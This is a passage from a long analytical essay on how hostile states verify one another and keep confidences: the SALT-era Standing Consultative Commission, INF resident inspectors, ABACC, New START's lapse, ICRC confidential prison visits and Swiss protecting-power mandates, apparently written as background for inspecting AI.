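Iran has to admit inspectors but can't send any of its own to Israel or the United States. If it thinks inspectors have abused their access, about all it can do is shut them out. The United States and the Soviet Union were better placed under their first arms control agreements. Each watched the other's missiles with its own satellites and could demand an explanation of what it saw, knowing the other could do the same. They made these demands through the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), a joint commission of the two governments in Geneva.

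### A commission with no referee

Under Article XIII of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, the SCC was to consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The second phrase let a government ask about odd activity without accusing the other side of breaking the treaty. Either side could also use the SCC to volunteer information, propose amendments or ask about unintended interference with its national technical means, the satellites and other remote sensors it used to watch the other side.

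The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) reprints the commission's regulations, which run to nine short paragraphs. The two commissioners took turns presiding, and each side paid its own costs. Neither commissioner could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. The regulations include no voting procedure and name nobody to settle a disagreement. A question could therefore end only if one side changed its conduct, the other accepted an explanation, or both agreed on a new rule.

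*US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (DeSimone, 1974), the American minutes of one late meeting, shows how closely the commissioners followed instructions from their capitals. At 10.30 p.m. on 18 June 1974, the Soviet deputy commissioner telephoned his American counterparts to say word had just come from Moscow. Half an hour later the Soviet commissioner, General Ustinov, handed over Moscow's wording for one paragraph about which shipyards could dismantle old submarines. The American commissioner, Sidney Graybeal, asked for two extra words. They initialled the finished documents after 2 a.m. and drank champagne. They agreed not to tell the press what time they had met, in case the odd hours caused speculation.

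These documents set out how to scrap old missile launchers so that the other side could see it from space. When a new missile submarine began sea trials, its owner had four months to dismantle the land-based launchers it replaced. Workers had to remove the door, the launch tube and other parts of each silo, then leave the hole open for six months before filling it with earth. Neither side had to admit inspectors, who might otherwise have done the same checking on the ground.

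### One complaint, from radar signal to Geneva

During Soviet missile tests in 1973, American intelligence several times picked up a new radar signal resembling that of the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system. The ABM Treaty prohibited testing air-defence radars "in an ABM mode", since a country with many anti-aircraft sites might otherwise turn them into a missile defence.

A Pentagon paper forwarded with the White House memorandum *SALT Compliance* (Connor, 1976) explains what Washington did with such information. Intelligence analysts first worked out what they had found. A working group then decided whether it raised a question under the treaty. Important or disputed cases went to the Verification Panel, a committee of senior officials. Only the President could decide to raise a question with the Soviets.

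In April 1974 analysts linked the signal to missile warheads re-entering the atmosphere. By early 1975 they were reasonably confident that it came from an SA-5 radar tracking long-range missiles. The American side raised the matter in Geneva that February but said only that an SA-5 radar "may have been" tracking missiles as they came down. A more detailed complaint would have told the Soviets more about American intelligence. Graybeal thought Soviet uncertainty about what the United States could see was one of the best deterrents to cheating.

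At the next session, the Soviets denied having tested any air-defence radar in an ABM mode. They said they had used the SA-5 radar as a measuring instrument on the test range, which the treaty allowed. The Americans could not easily object, because they had stated in 1972 that they would not count radars used for range safety or instrumentation. Graybeal later told the Senate that this statement "may have hurt us".

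By then, however, the Americans had detected no such use of the radar since late February. In April they offered to consider the matter closed, and the Soviets agreed.

The SCC never established what the radar had been for. The Pentagon paper found the Soviet explanation doubtful because the Soviets had other radars that could do the job. The State Department's compliance report of July 1979, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee also reprinted, called the activity ambiguous and added that turning the SA-5 into a missile defence would have taken much more testing. The Soviets may have stopped because the Americans had caught them, or because the tests were finished. Either way, the activity ended without a Soviet admission.

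Washington's slow review also had an advantage. In October and November 1975 an American early-warning satellite detected events that might have been Soviet lasers trying to blind it. Analysts concluded that the events were fires from broken gas pipelines, so the United States did not raise the matter.

### Silos and shelters

In 1973 the United States saw the Soviets building extra silos of a new design. The Interim Agreement, the companion to the ABM Treaty, banned new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. President Nixon raised the issue with Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that June, and the Soviets replied that the silos were underground launch-control centres.

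American analysts came to agree, but they worried that the Soviets might later convert the silos. If construction continued at every missile base, there could eventually be about 150. The United States raised the issue again in the SCC in 1975 and received the same answer. The Soviet explanation was correct, but the United States did not accept it and close the question until early 1977, after checking it against its own intelligence.

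The main Soviet complaint was that shelters over American Minuteman missile silos hid the silos from Soviet satellites. The Interim Agreement banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification. The United States had used small shelters since 1962 to keep the weather off construction work, but in 1973 it began using much larger ones, of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve were in place at any time, each for 10 days to four weeks.

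The Americans insisted that the shelters were only for protection from the weather, but Graybeal later called them the one "real and legitimate" Soviet concern. In 1977 the United States cut the shelters' size by almost half. The Soviets said they still blocked the view, and in May 1979 the United States stopped using them. The next month the two sides signed SALT II, a treaty on offensive weapons, in which they agreed not to cover silos with shelters that impeded verification.

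Meanwhile, the Americans had complained about a large net over a Soviet test silo. The Soviets denied that the Interim Agreement covered it but took it down. In both cases, a government that claimed to be within its rights gave up a cover that the other side objected to. Each had good reason to, because it wanted the other's silos to stay visible.

### Admissions and counter-complaints

The Soviets also admitted a breach before the Americans could raise it. They were supposed to dismantle 51 old launchers by early 1976, but had not finished 41 of them in time. They told the SCC, promised to finish by 1 June, and agreed to start no more sea trials of replacement submarines until they had. Graybeal called this the only clear Soviet violation he knew of, and it broke the SCC's procedures rather than the limits on missiles.

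The State Department reported that the Soviets met both conditions. The newspaper columnist Jack Anderson wrote that American intelligence found the work unfinished until October. The State Department acknowledged minor discrepancies at some sites but said that none of the launchers could fire a missile or return to service quickly.

The CIA's Raymond McCrory told the senators that in 1975 American analysts had expected the Soviets to report six new submarine launchers above the level at which they had to start scrapping older ones. The Soviets reported 23, and the analysts then confirmed the figure. Reporting more launchers than the other side has detected is fairly good evidence of honesty. But the Soviets didn't know how many the Americans had detected, so fear of getting caught could also explain the report.

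The Soviets wanted the complaints to look balanced, so when their own conduct was getting too much attention, they made sure the Americans had something to defend as well. Robert Buchheim, who succeeded Graybeal as commissioner, testified that the SCC spent only a small fraction of its time on compliance questions and divided that time about equally between the two sides' complaints.

One such complaint concerned 177 American launchers for Atlas and Titan missiles, which the United States had retired by 1966. Most of the launchers now belonged to private owners or local governments, and the committee's chairman said one in Idaho held pesticides. Graybeal thought the Soviets raised the issue partly to "keep the scorecard even". The number of complaints against each side was therefore a poor guide to how well that side was complying.

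Several other questions ended without either side admitting fault:

| Question | Raised by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet SS-19 missile was about 50% larger than the "light" missile before it | United States, 1975 | The Soviets had never agreed to a size limit; SALT II later set one |
| A new Soviet radar for missile defence on the Kamchatka Peninsula | United States, 1975 | The Soviets said it was on an existing test range; the two sides clarified the rule for new ranges |
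| The 177 old American launchers | Soviet Union, 1975 | The United States supplied information about them; SALT II excluded them |
| A new American radar on Shemya Island, Alaska | Soviet Union, 1975 | The United States explained that it was for early warning, tracking objects in space and verification |

The SS-19 case shows how little weight the Soviets gave to an agreement's "spirit". The United States had declared in 1972 that it would treat any missile significantly larger than the existing light ones as heavy. The Soviets openly disagreed, then deployed the SS-19. Graybeal told the senators that the Soviets cared about the letter of an agreement, and that even their silence did not mean consent.

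Yet he wanted some rules to stay imprecise. If the treaty had defined testing "in an ABM mode" with exact numbers, the Soviets could have designed a test just outside those limits. The IAEA reassured the states it inspected by relying on measurable questions, but a little vagueness in the ABM Treaty gave each side more room to challenge the other.

### Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 American satellites detected a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A radar in the interior could also help guide missile defences. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia.

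The Soviets said the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking satellites, a purpose the treaty exempted. They had defended the SA-5 in a similar way, but they could end that dispute by no longer using a radar in missile tests. Ending this one would be much harder, because they would have to abandon an expensive building and appear to admit a violation.

President Reagan took the dispute outside the SCC's private meetings in January 1984, when he sent Congress a public report accusing the Soviets of violating several agreements. The report described the radar as almost certainly a violation, and the next year's report called it a violation without qualification. The Soviets replied with accusations, including complaints about American radars in Greenland and Britain. In 1986 the United States cited Soviet violations when it announced that it would no longer observe the limits in SALT II, which it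 had never ratified.

In 1987 the Soviets let a group of American congressmen tour the unfinished radar. In September 1989 they agreed to dismantle it. The following month the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet legislature that the radar had violated the ABM Treaty.

Shevardnadze's admission, which took six years to get, showed that the Americans had been right and the Soviet explanation had been false. The SCC had no way to make the Soviets accept the satellite evidence. Even so, American satellites had found the radar before it was finished, and it never went into service.

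### Did the SCC excuse cheating?

Critics had been saying since the 1970s that the SCC relabeled violations as "ambiguities" and then forgot about them. Melvin Laird, a former US defense secretary, accused the Soviets in *Reader's Digest* of repeated and flagrant violations. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, complained that American concerns went into the SCC and disappeared.

Senator John Glenn argued at the 1979 hearing that a president who had worked hard to persuade the country to accept a treaty would not want to announce soon afterwards that the other side was breaking it. The privacy of the SCC would make such a violation easier to hide. Senator Edmund Muskie added that the public tends to believe a specific accusation that gets no specific answer.

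The Pentagon paper in Connor partly concedes this, saying that secrecy may have contributed to rumours and false allegations about SALT. President Ford wrote on the paper that publishing an account of the disputes "may answer responsible critics".

Graybeal disagreed with Glenn about the incentives. He thought an administration that valued a treaty would raise a problem early, because an unresolved suspicion would eventually destroy the agreement. Buchheim defended the SCC's privacy, saying the Soviets would tolerate almost any language in a confidential meeting, even the word "cheating", but reacted badly to public accusations. They had complained in the SCC about American press leaks in 1975, and in 1978 they objected when the US government published its own paper on compliance.

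Defenders also argued that the SCC could work only if both governments wanted it to. Graybeal and the arms control analyst Michael Krepon made this case in 1985, when many of Reagan's officials disliked the agreements the SCC was meant to protect. Lack of political support may well have prolonged the Krasnoyarsk dispute, but it can't explain why the Soviets built the radar, since they started building it before Reagan published his first report.

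Graybeal's account of what a state must weigh before cheating suggests how much political backing could matter. Cheating brings a military gain, but hiding a programme causes delays, costs money and may make the weapon less reliable, and the other side may find out. Suppose a forbidden radar is worth 10 to a state, and the state loses 2 by hiding it. The rival has a 50% chance of finding the radar, and the state would lose another 20 if the rival responded. If the rival always responds to what it finds, the expected loss is 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 12, which is more than the radar is worth, so the state is better off not cheating. If the rival responds only half the time, the expected loss falls to 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 20 = 7, and the state is better off cheating.

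The SCC could help the two sides clear up a misunderstanding, or give a side that was cheating a chance to stop quietly before the other retaliated. The record of the 1970s suggests it did this fairly well when the conduct was easy to change. It couldn't improve the satellites or force a government to respond. Critics are right that it also couldn't punish a determined violator, but the treaty never gave it that power.

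### Inspectors at each other's factories

Satellites can't see inside a closed missile container, so the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further than earlier agreements and let each side station inspectors at one of the other's factories. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* describes how 30 Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years. They watched every truck that left, to confirm that none carried the banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at the Hercules company's plant in Utah.

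The factory at Votkinsk could still make the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. The inspectors therefore had to tell the two apart, and they could examine shipments large enough to contain an SS-20.

Each side could retaliate in kind if the other's inspectors behaved badly. If the Americans held up trucks at Votkinsk without good reason, the Soviets could hold up trucks in Utah. Neither government needed an arbiter to do this, and both knew about the possibility in advance. A foreign inspector inside a missile factory might still be a spy, but the host country had its own inspectors inside the other country's factory.

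Although both sides had equal rights, resident inspectors probably gave the Americans more new information than they gave the Soviets. Graybeal told the senators that a Soviet official who wanted to check an old American silo could look up its sale in county records, or drive there and look. The Americans could do nothing comparable in the Soviet Union. Graybeal pointed out that secrecy was an asset to the Soviets and that they expected something in return for giving it up.

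### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil were regional rivals. Each worried about the other's nuclear programme, and the rest of the world worried about both. Neither had joined the NPT when they created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in 1991. Each country's inspectors check the other's facilities, and each country appoints two of the four members of the commission that runs the agency.

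ABACC inspectors usually work for nuclear institutions at home and join the agency for particular missions. They therefore know the technology and have a national interest in finding anything the neighbour is hiding. A Brazilian inspector who makes unreasonable demands in Argentina can expect Argentine inspectors to make similar demands in Brazil.

The two countries might overlook each other's secrets if both wanted to hide something from the rest of the world. The IAEA reduces this risk by also inspecting both countries, under an agreement that the two states, ABACC and the IAEA signed in December 1991. Without the IAEA's inspections, the arrangement may still reassure neighbours, but other governments have less reason to trust it.

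ABACC is weaker evidence than Votkinsk that mutual inspection can work between enemies, because much of the hostility between Argentina and Brazil had gone before the inspectors arrived. Both countries had returned to civilian rule in the 1980s, and their presidents had already visited each other's sensitive nuclear sites.

### How often states inspect each other

The most systematic figures come from a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral treaties used inspectors from the parties themselves 95% of the time and inspectors from an institution 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time.

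They attribute the difference to the difficulty of coordinating so many mutual inspections. If every party inspects every other, two parties need two sets of inspections, five need 20, and 190 need almost 36,000. They also think other governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated.

All ten promises in the database not to interfere with national technical means appear in bilateral treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. The disputes over the Minuteman shelters and the Soviet net were about rules of this kind. Institutional inspectors, by contrast, used remote monitoring such as cameras and seals eight to nine times as often as inspectors from the parties did.

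These figures describe how governments designed their agreements, not how well they worked. They count mechanisms rather than inspections, so one detailed treaty can add many to the total. The bilateral figures probably also reflect the habits of Washington and Moscow, which negotiated many of these treaties. Still, the figures show that two adversaries normally chose mutual inspection, and that ABACC, a bilateral agency with its own secretariat, is unusual.

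### The end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. The two sides paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic.

The inspections never resumed. In August 2022, after Western governments imposed sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, Russia barred American inspectors from its sites. It argued that restrictions on visas and flights prevented Russian inspectors from reaching the United States, so inspections would benefit only the Americans. The United States denied that Russian inspectors faced these obstacles. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the United States responded by withholding data and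 revoking Russian inspectors' visas.

Russia's argument may have been a pretext, since it was also trying to pressure the United States over Ukraine. Reciprocity makes such a pretext easy to find, because a government that wants inspectors out can claim that its own inspectors are not getting equal treatment. When the other side responds in kind, as it is entitled to, even less of the arrangement remains.

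New START expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. The Russian newspaper Kommersant contradicts those reports in *Садитесь, тройка!*, saying that the two countries have had no arms control treaty, tacit understanding or talks on a new agreement since the expiry. Any such deal would have run out in August.

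Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits temporarily if the United States did too. According to Kommersant, Washington wasn't interested because it didn't want to limit its arsenal while China was expanding its own. A 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war, which the SCC also once oversaw, remains in force, but it doesn't limit either side's weapons.

In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said a replacement for New START would need "very lengthy, meticulous, and expert-level negotiations" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 October President Trump said he was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, at a summit in China in November (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*). Peskov wanted future talks to take account of British and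 French weapons too. By late October nothing had replaced the treaty or its inspections.

Bringing in China, Britain and France would make reciprocity harder to arrange. Their arsenals are much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, so equal access would not expose all five countries equally. If the United States built more weapons in response to a Russian breach, it would also alarm China, even if China had done nothing wrong.

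Reciprocity gave the United States and the Soviet Union about as much to lose as each other, and each could readily respond if the other abused the arrangement, so neither had to believe the other was honest. This was enough to keep inspectors at Votkinsk and in Utah for 13 years because both governments wanted the access they got in return. The threat of losing that access has little force once a government no longer values it.

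## Confidentiality: how the Red Cross gains access to prisoners

The ICRC offers governments confidentiality in return for access to their prisoners. Its delegates tell the authorities who run a prison what they found there, and normally tell nobody else. The ICRC holds no prisoners of its own, so it can't retaliate when a government refuses access, as Washington and Moscow could have done by closing their own missile factories to inspectors. The SCC also kept its proceedings private, but only the two rivals took part in them, whereas an ICRC delegate leaves one side's prison knowing things that the other side would very much like to hear.

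### What happens on a visit

The ICRC settles the terms of a visit before its delegates enter, and it treats five of them as non-negotiable. Delegates must be able to see all the detainees covered by the Geneva Conventions or by an agreement with the authorities, and enter all the premises those detainees use. They must be able to interview detainees of their choice in private, and return as often as necessary. They also need a full list of detainees or permission to compile one.

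These terms make it harder for a captor to hide mistreatment during a visit. If delegates had no list of prisoners, the captor could move the worst-treated ones elsewhere for the day. If guards listened in or chose which prisoners spoke, delegates would probably hear few complaints.

The ICRC learned the need for private interviews from its own failures. Before the Second World War, the treaty rules on visits did not make them compulsory. The ICRC admits in *Visits to persons deprived of their freedom* that this gap, and the presence of Nazi officers on some visits, kept it from getting a full picture of the camps. In June 1944 the SS cleaned up the Theresienstadt ghetto, in occupied Czechoslovakia, before letting in an ICRC delegate, Maurice Rossel. SS officers accompanied him, and he wrote a favourable report. The 1949 Geneva Conventions made private interviews a right.

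Suppose a team of Red Cross delegates arrives at a military prison holding 400 captured soldiers. The delegates first meet the commandant, explain what they want to do, and ask about any transfers, deaths or escapes since the last visit. Staff then show them around the prison, including the kitchens, the punishment cells and the interrogation rooms.

Next, the delegates choose which prisoners to talk to and meet them without guards present, for as long as they need. The team often includes a doctor, who may examine anyone who seems to have been tortured. Only the doctor can read the medical files. Delegates write down the names of prisoners who need following up. If one of those prisoners is missing at the next visit, the commandant has to explain where he went.

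At a final meeting, the delegates give the commandant their findings and recommendations and note the replies. They may also send a written report to more senior officials. They pass on what a prisoner told them only with the prisoner's consent, because the commandant might work out who complained.

The ICRC's policy text, *Protecting people deprived of their liberty* (2016), describes the aim as improving conditions, not judging the captor. Delegates try to distinguish deliberate cruelty from negligence or lack of means, and sometimes they supply soap or medicine or repair the water system. One prison commissioner, whom the ICRC chose to quote, was suspicious at first but after about ten years considered the organization his greatest ally.

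### What each side gets from silence

A captor that lets ICRC delegates in gets practical help and avoids bad publicity. If its enemy also lets them in, the captor gets news of its own captured soldiers. The ICRC gets access to prisoners and franker conversations with officials. Its memorandum *The ICRC's privilege of non-disclosure of confidential information* (2016) adds that confidentiality protects its staff, who travel through war zones without armed guards.

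Suppose visits are worth 5 to a government, which would lose 50 if the findings reached a court. It will admit delegates as long as it thinks the risk of disclosure is below 10%. A government that tortures its prisoners might lose 200, so it will admit them only if it thinks the risk is below 2.5%. If courts obtained the ICRC's findings in one case in 20, the first government would still admit delegates but the second would refuse. Even occasional disclosure would shut delegates out of the prisons where they are needed most. But a government that places no value on the visits has no reason to allow them, even if it fully trusts the ICRC to keep its findings confidential.

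The ICRC says it may break confidentiality and publicly denounce violations its delegates have witnessed if it has tried everything else, dialogue has broken down, and it believes speaking out would serve the detainees. It has to do this rarely enough that captors keep admitting it, but a captor sure of permanent silence would have less reason to change anything.

Myanmar is one of the rare examples. The ICRC stopped visiting prisons there around the end of 2005 because the military government would not let delegates see prisoners alone. In June 2007 it publicly accused the government of major and repeated violations, including forcing prisoners to carry supplies for the army. The ICRC returned to the prisons only in 2013, under a nominally civilian government. The denunciation seems to have achieved little by itself, but it did not put the prison visits at risk, because they had already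 stopped.

### Why a captor might believe the promise

The ICRC has worked for detainees since 1870 and began visiting prisoners of war during the First World War. An ICRC brochure (2022) lists later visits to captives in Vietnam, Afghanistan, South Africa and El Salvador, and during the Falklands and Iran–Iraq wars. Delegates had something they could leak after every visit, so the ICRC's record of discretion is based on far more occasions than the IAEA's record of contradicting its sponsors.

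The Geneva Conventions also give the ICRC a right to visit prisoners of war and civilians interned in wars between states. In a civil war it can only offer to visit, and the authorities may refuse.

The ICRC's staff sign contracts that bind them to secrecy even after they leave the organization. But delegates remember what they have seen, so a captor has to worry about whether a court could make them testify. An engineer might one day build an AI system that cannot disclose what it saw.

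### The Simić decision

In *Simić*, a case about crimes in northern Bosnia at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the prosecutor wanted to call a former ICRC employee as a witness. The judges ruled in July 1999 that the ICRC was entitled to prevent the testimony.

The judges inferred the rule that ICRC staff need not testify, because no clause in the Geneva Conventions states it. The Conventions give the ICRC a unique role in protecting victims of war, and the judges held that states must also have meant to give it the means to do that job. They found from the evidence that the ICRC could not work without confidentiality. They concluded that the 188 states that had ratified the Conventions had accepted a duty to prevent such testimony, and that the ICRC had a right to the same protection under customary law, the unwritten law that comes from what states consistently do and accept as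 binding.

The ICRC worried that testimony in *Simić* could lead authorities everywhere to refuse it access to their prisons. A commander in another war would learn that a delegate who visited his cells could later testify against him. The ICRC might then lose access to thousands of prisoners because a court had heard one witness. Nobody can measure that loss in advance, and the judges relied partly on the ICRC's own account of it. One of the three judges, David Hunt, agreed with the result but thought that courts should be able to weigh the competing interests in an exceptional case.

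States wrote the majority's view into the rules of the permanent International Criminal Court. Under Rule 73, the court can't obtain the ICRC's information, or testimony from its current or former staff, unless the ICRC agrees or has already made the information public. If the evidence is very important, the court can consult the ICRC but can't compel it to disclose anything. No other organisation has this privilege. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon copied the main clause in 2009, and the body that took over the remaining work of the Yugoslav and Rwandan tribunals adopted a similar rule in 2012.

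The rule protects the ICRC's knowledge of a crime but doesn't restrict other evidence. A former prisoner can still testify that guards beat him, even if he told a delegate the same thing at the time. The court can't ask the delegate to confirm it.

National law adds protection. Debuf (2016), in *Tools to do the job*, counts 103 countries that had granted the ICRC privileges and immunities by April 2015. Recent agreements also oblige the government to keep the ICRC's reports secret, which bars it from publishing only the flattering parts. If a government publishes an incomplete or inaccurate version, the ICRC reserves the right to release the whole report.

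### October 1942

The most serious criticism of the ICRC's silence concerns the Holocaust. In 1942 its staff drafted a public appeal to the warring states. The draft criticised the deportation of civilians, among other things, but named neither Germany nor the Jews. On 14 October the ICRC's governing committee met in Geneva to decide whether to issue it. Many members were in favour, but Philipp Etter, a member who was also President of Switzerland that year, spoke against it, and the committee dropped the appeal.

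The committee's members doubted that an appeal would change anything, and they feared it would endanger the ICRC's work in German prisoner-of-war camps. The 1929 treaty allowed delegates to visit British, American and French prisoners there, but no treaty gave them a similar right to visit deported civilians.

When the ICRC visits detainees, it normally keeps quiet about how they are treated, and those same prisoners benefit from its access. In 1942, it kept quiet about one group to protect its access to another. Germany let it into hardly any concentration camps until the last weeks of the war and kept it away from Soviet prisoners of war, about three million of whom died.

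A mild appeal might well have saved nobody, as the committee expected. But the ICRC has since called Auschwitz the greatest failure in its history. Debuf notes that members of its governing body, all Swiss citizens, may no longer hold high public office in Switzerland, which would exclude someone in Etter's position.

### The leaked reports on American prisons

In October 2003, ICRC delegates visiting the American-run prison at Abu Ghraib in Iraq found detainees held naked in dark, empty cells. They broke off the visit and demanded an explanation. The abuse continued, and over the next few weeks guards took many of the photographs that later became notorious. The criminal investigation began in January 2004 because an American soldier handed the photographs to military investigators.

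The following month, the ICRC gave the American-led coalition a report summarising the abuse its delegates had found in Iraq, which in some cases amounted to torture. The *Wall Street Journal* published the report in May, soon after the photographs appeared on television. The ICRC objected to the publication, even though the report showed that its delegates had noticed the abuse and complained about it.

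Another leak, in 2009, revealed a 2007 report on 14 men whom the CIA had held in secret prisons. The ICRC could interview them only after the United States moved them to Guantánamo Bay in 2006, and it concluded that the CIA had tortured them. Like the IAEA's inspectors in Iraq before 1991, delegates could not visit places the government had hidden from them.

The ICRC did not authorise these leaks, and it went on visiting Guantánamo afterwards. Other captors could therefore still trust it to keep its word, though they had learned that someone on their own side might leak a report. The Abu Ghraib case does more to weaken the claim that private complaints work. The ICRC's warnings reached the right people, but the abuse continued, and it was one soldier's evidence that started an investigation.

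### Ukrainian prisoners in Russia

Russia and Ukraine must both admit the ICRC under treaty. Its delegates have visited more than 9,800 prisoners of war since 2022, mostly in Ukraine, according to Vedomosti's *МККК получил более 300 000 запросов о поиске пропавших в украинском конфликте* (2026). They have visited none in Russia since 2024. Cyprus Mail's *Red Cross says no access to Ukrainian POWs in two years* (2026) reports that UN investigators have gathered evidence of systematic torture in Russian detention centres. Russia denies mistreating prisoners.

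For a time the ICRC said little even about being refused access. In February 2026 its director-general, Pierre Krähenbühl, told Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of RFE/RL, that the number of Russian refusals was confidential. He added, "We cannot impose our will." In July the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, raised the matter of access in Russia, and in September the ICRC publicly confirmed that it had had no access there since 2024.

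Some of the ICRC's work doesn't depend on visits. Vedomosti reports that by the end of October the ICRC had registered 302,000 requests to trace people missing on both sides and had given 19,000 families some news. The first figure partly reflects a new counting method that includes preliminary requests. Families of confirmed prisoners can also send letters, which the ICRC hands to the detaining authorities.

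But a prisoner whom Russia has not confirmed holding is much harder to protect. *Russia has kept the Red Cross away from Ukrainian POWs since 2024* (Stanovych, 2026) cites Ukrainian officials who say that about 1,500 such captives face prosecution. One captive's wife told Stanovych that Russia moves prisoners to another prison whenever their families locate them.

In October Russia let a papal envoy, Cardinal Matteo Zuppi, visit Ukrainian prisoners. Ukraine's human rights commissioner, Dmytro Lubinets, cites the visit as proof that pressure works and that the ICRC has not pressed hard enough, according to UA.News' *Lubinec criticized the Red Cross for not putting enough pressure on Russia*. The visit is weak evidence for this, because Russia may have had its own reasons to please the Vatican, and one visit gives much less access than the right to return and to choose whom to interview. Still,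 it shows Russia will sometimes admit an outsider. Ukraine is also negotiating for a monitoring group from other countries and has sent Russia a list of candidates.

### Palestinian detainees in Israel

For decades Israel gave the ICRC lists of Palestinian detainees and allowed regular visits. It stopped both after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Freiberg reports in *Red Cross meets officials at Israeli detention facility* that Israel defended the ban partly by pointing to Hamas's refusal to let the ICRC see the hostages in Gaza. Under this argument from reciprocity, Palestinian detainees lose visits because Hamas denied them to the hostages.

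In May 2026 the Israeli government offered a compromise. *Israel continues to bar Red Cross representatives from meeting Palestinian detainees* (Arnaout, 2026) cites a Haaretz report that delegates could tour prisons and meet the staff but could not talk privately with detainees. Private talks are the part of a visit that is hardest to stage.

Israel's High Court overturned the blanket ban in June after a petition by four human rights groups. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Israeli High Court overturns ban on Red Cross visits to security prisoners*, the court found that the ban had no legal basis, went against decades of precedent and violated the detainees' rights. The court set no date for visits to resume. On 9 September an ICRC team toured a military detention facility without meeting any detainees, and the head of its Israel office called the tour "a step in the right direction".

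In late October the ICRC confirmed that it had received a list of names. Yohanan's *For first time since Oct. 7, Red Cross confirms it received list* describes the list as the first complete information on detainees from Gaza since the war began. According to Libnanews' *Palestinian prisoners*, a Palestinian group that searches for missing people considers the list incomplete. Visits had still not resumed by mid-November.

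Palestinian organisations estimated in October that Israel held about 9,300 detainees. The Israeli Public Defender's Office has found severe and systematic violence by guards and deprivation of food, though the prison service denies systematic abuse. elDiarioAR's *Cómo Israel convirtió su sistema de prisiones en un arma* quotes the director of Addameer, a Palestinian prisoners' rights group, as saying that more than 100 people have died in custody in three years. She also describes a 17-year-old who died in March 2025 and who had probably starved, according to an Israeli judge.

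The High Court contributed at least as much to the recent progress as the ICRC's confidentiality did, because the court could give the government orders and the ICRC could only make requests.

### The case against silence

Critics argue that the ICRC's silence protects abusers, and Abu Ghraib is good evidence for this. They also object to its neutrality when one side's crimes are much worse, because treating both sides alike is itself a choice. Ukraine's foreign ministry summoned the head of the ICRC's mission over what it considered false parallels between Ukraine and Russia.

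Secrecy also makes it hard for victims and their families to judge the ICRC, because they can't tell a determined secret effort from no effort. In *The Red Cross came to Kibbutz Nirim. I had questions for them* (The Times of Israel, 2026), a resident of the kibbutz, which Hamas attacked in 2023, describes questioning a visiting delegation. She read out a message from a former hostage who had been ill in the tunnels of Gaza and felt abandoned. The delegates explained that much of what the ICRC had tried to do for the hostages was known only to its leadership.

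The ICRC replies that prosecutors and campaigners can punish or expose abuses, while its own job is to persuade captors to stop them as they happen. To do that, it needs the captors to let it visit the prisoners.

The prisoner releases in Yemen in 2020 and 2023 show what this access can achieve. Each side held people the other wanted back, but neither would have trusted the other to collect them. The ICRC flew the detainees between airports controlled by the opposing sides. Before the flights, its delegates spoke to each detainee in private to confirm their identity and check that they wanted to go. Reciprocity explains much of this success, because both sides gained from every flight, and the UN helped negotiate the deals. But the exchanges also needed someone whom both sides would let into their prisons.

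The ICRC's defense of its silence is much less convincing when it has no access, because silence then protects only the hope of future visits. The ICRC can announce that a government has shut it out without revealing anything a prisoner or guard told it in confidence. It now says this publicly about both Russia and Israel, and it could probably have done so earlier about Russia without giving other captors much reason to doubt its discretion.

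## Swiss protecting power mandates between hostile states

A Swiss ambassador who carries a message between two hostile governments is supposed to keep his opinions out of it. "Nothing of me should be in the message," Philippe Welti, Switzerland's ambassador in Tehran from 2004 to 2008, said in Swissinfo's *‘Good officer’ looks back on Tehran role*. An ICRC delegate has more freedom, since he can tell a government what he thinks of its prisons as long as he does so in private.

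### How a mandate comes about

When a state breaks off relations with another, its diplomats go home, but they may leave behind an embassy building and thousands of fellow citizens. The two governments may still need to talk. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations allows the departing state to entrust its premises and interests to a third state that the host state accepts.

Switzerland can offer to act as a protecting power or wait for a request, but the state that wants representation, the state that will host it, and Switzerland must all agree before the mandate starts. After Iran and Saudi Arabia broke off relations in January 2016, both accepted a Swiss offer, and negotiations on the terms began that February. The Swiss Federal Council's *Good offices* (2017) announced the signed agreements, which covered only consular services, on 25 October 2017, almost 22 months after the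 break.

A host state can also block a mandate by doing nothing. In April 2019 Switzerland announced that it would represent the United States in Venezuela once Venezuela approved. No such mandate appears in the list that the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs published in December 2024.

### Passports, premises and messages

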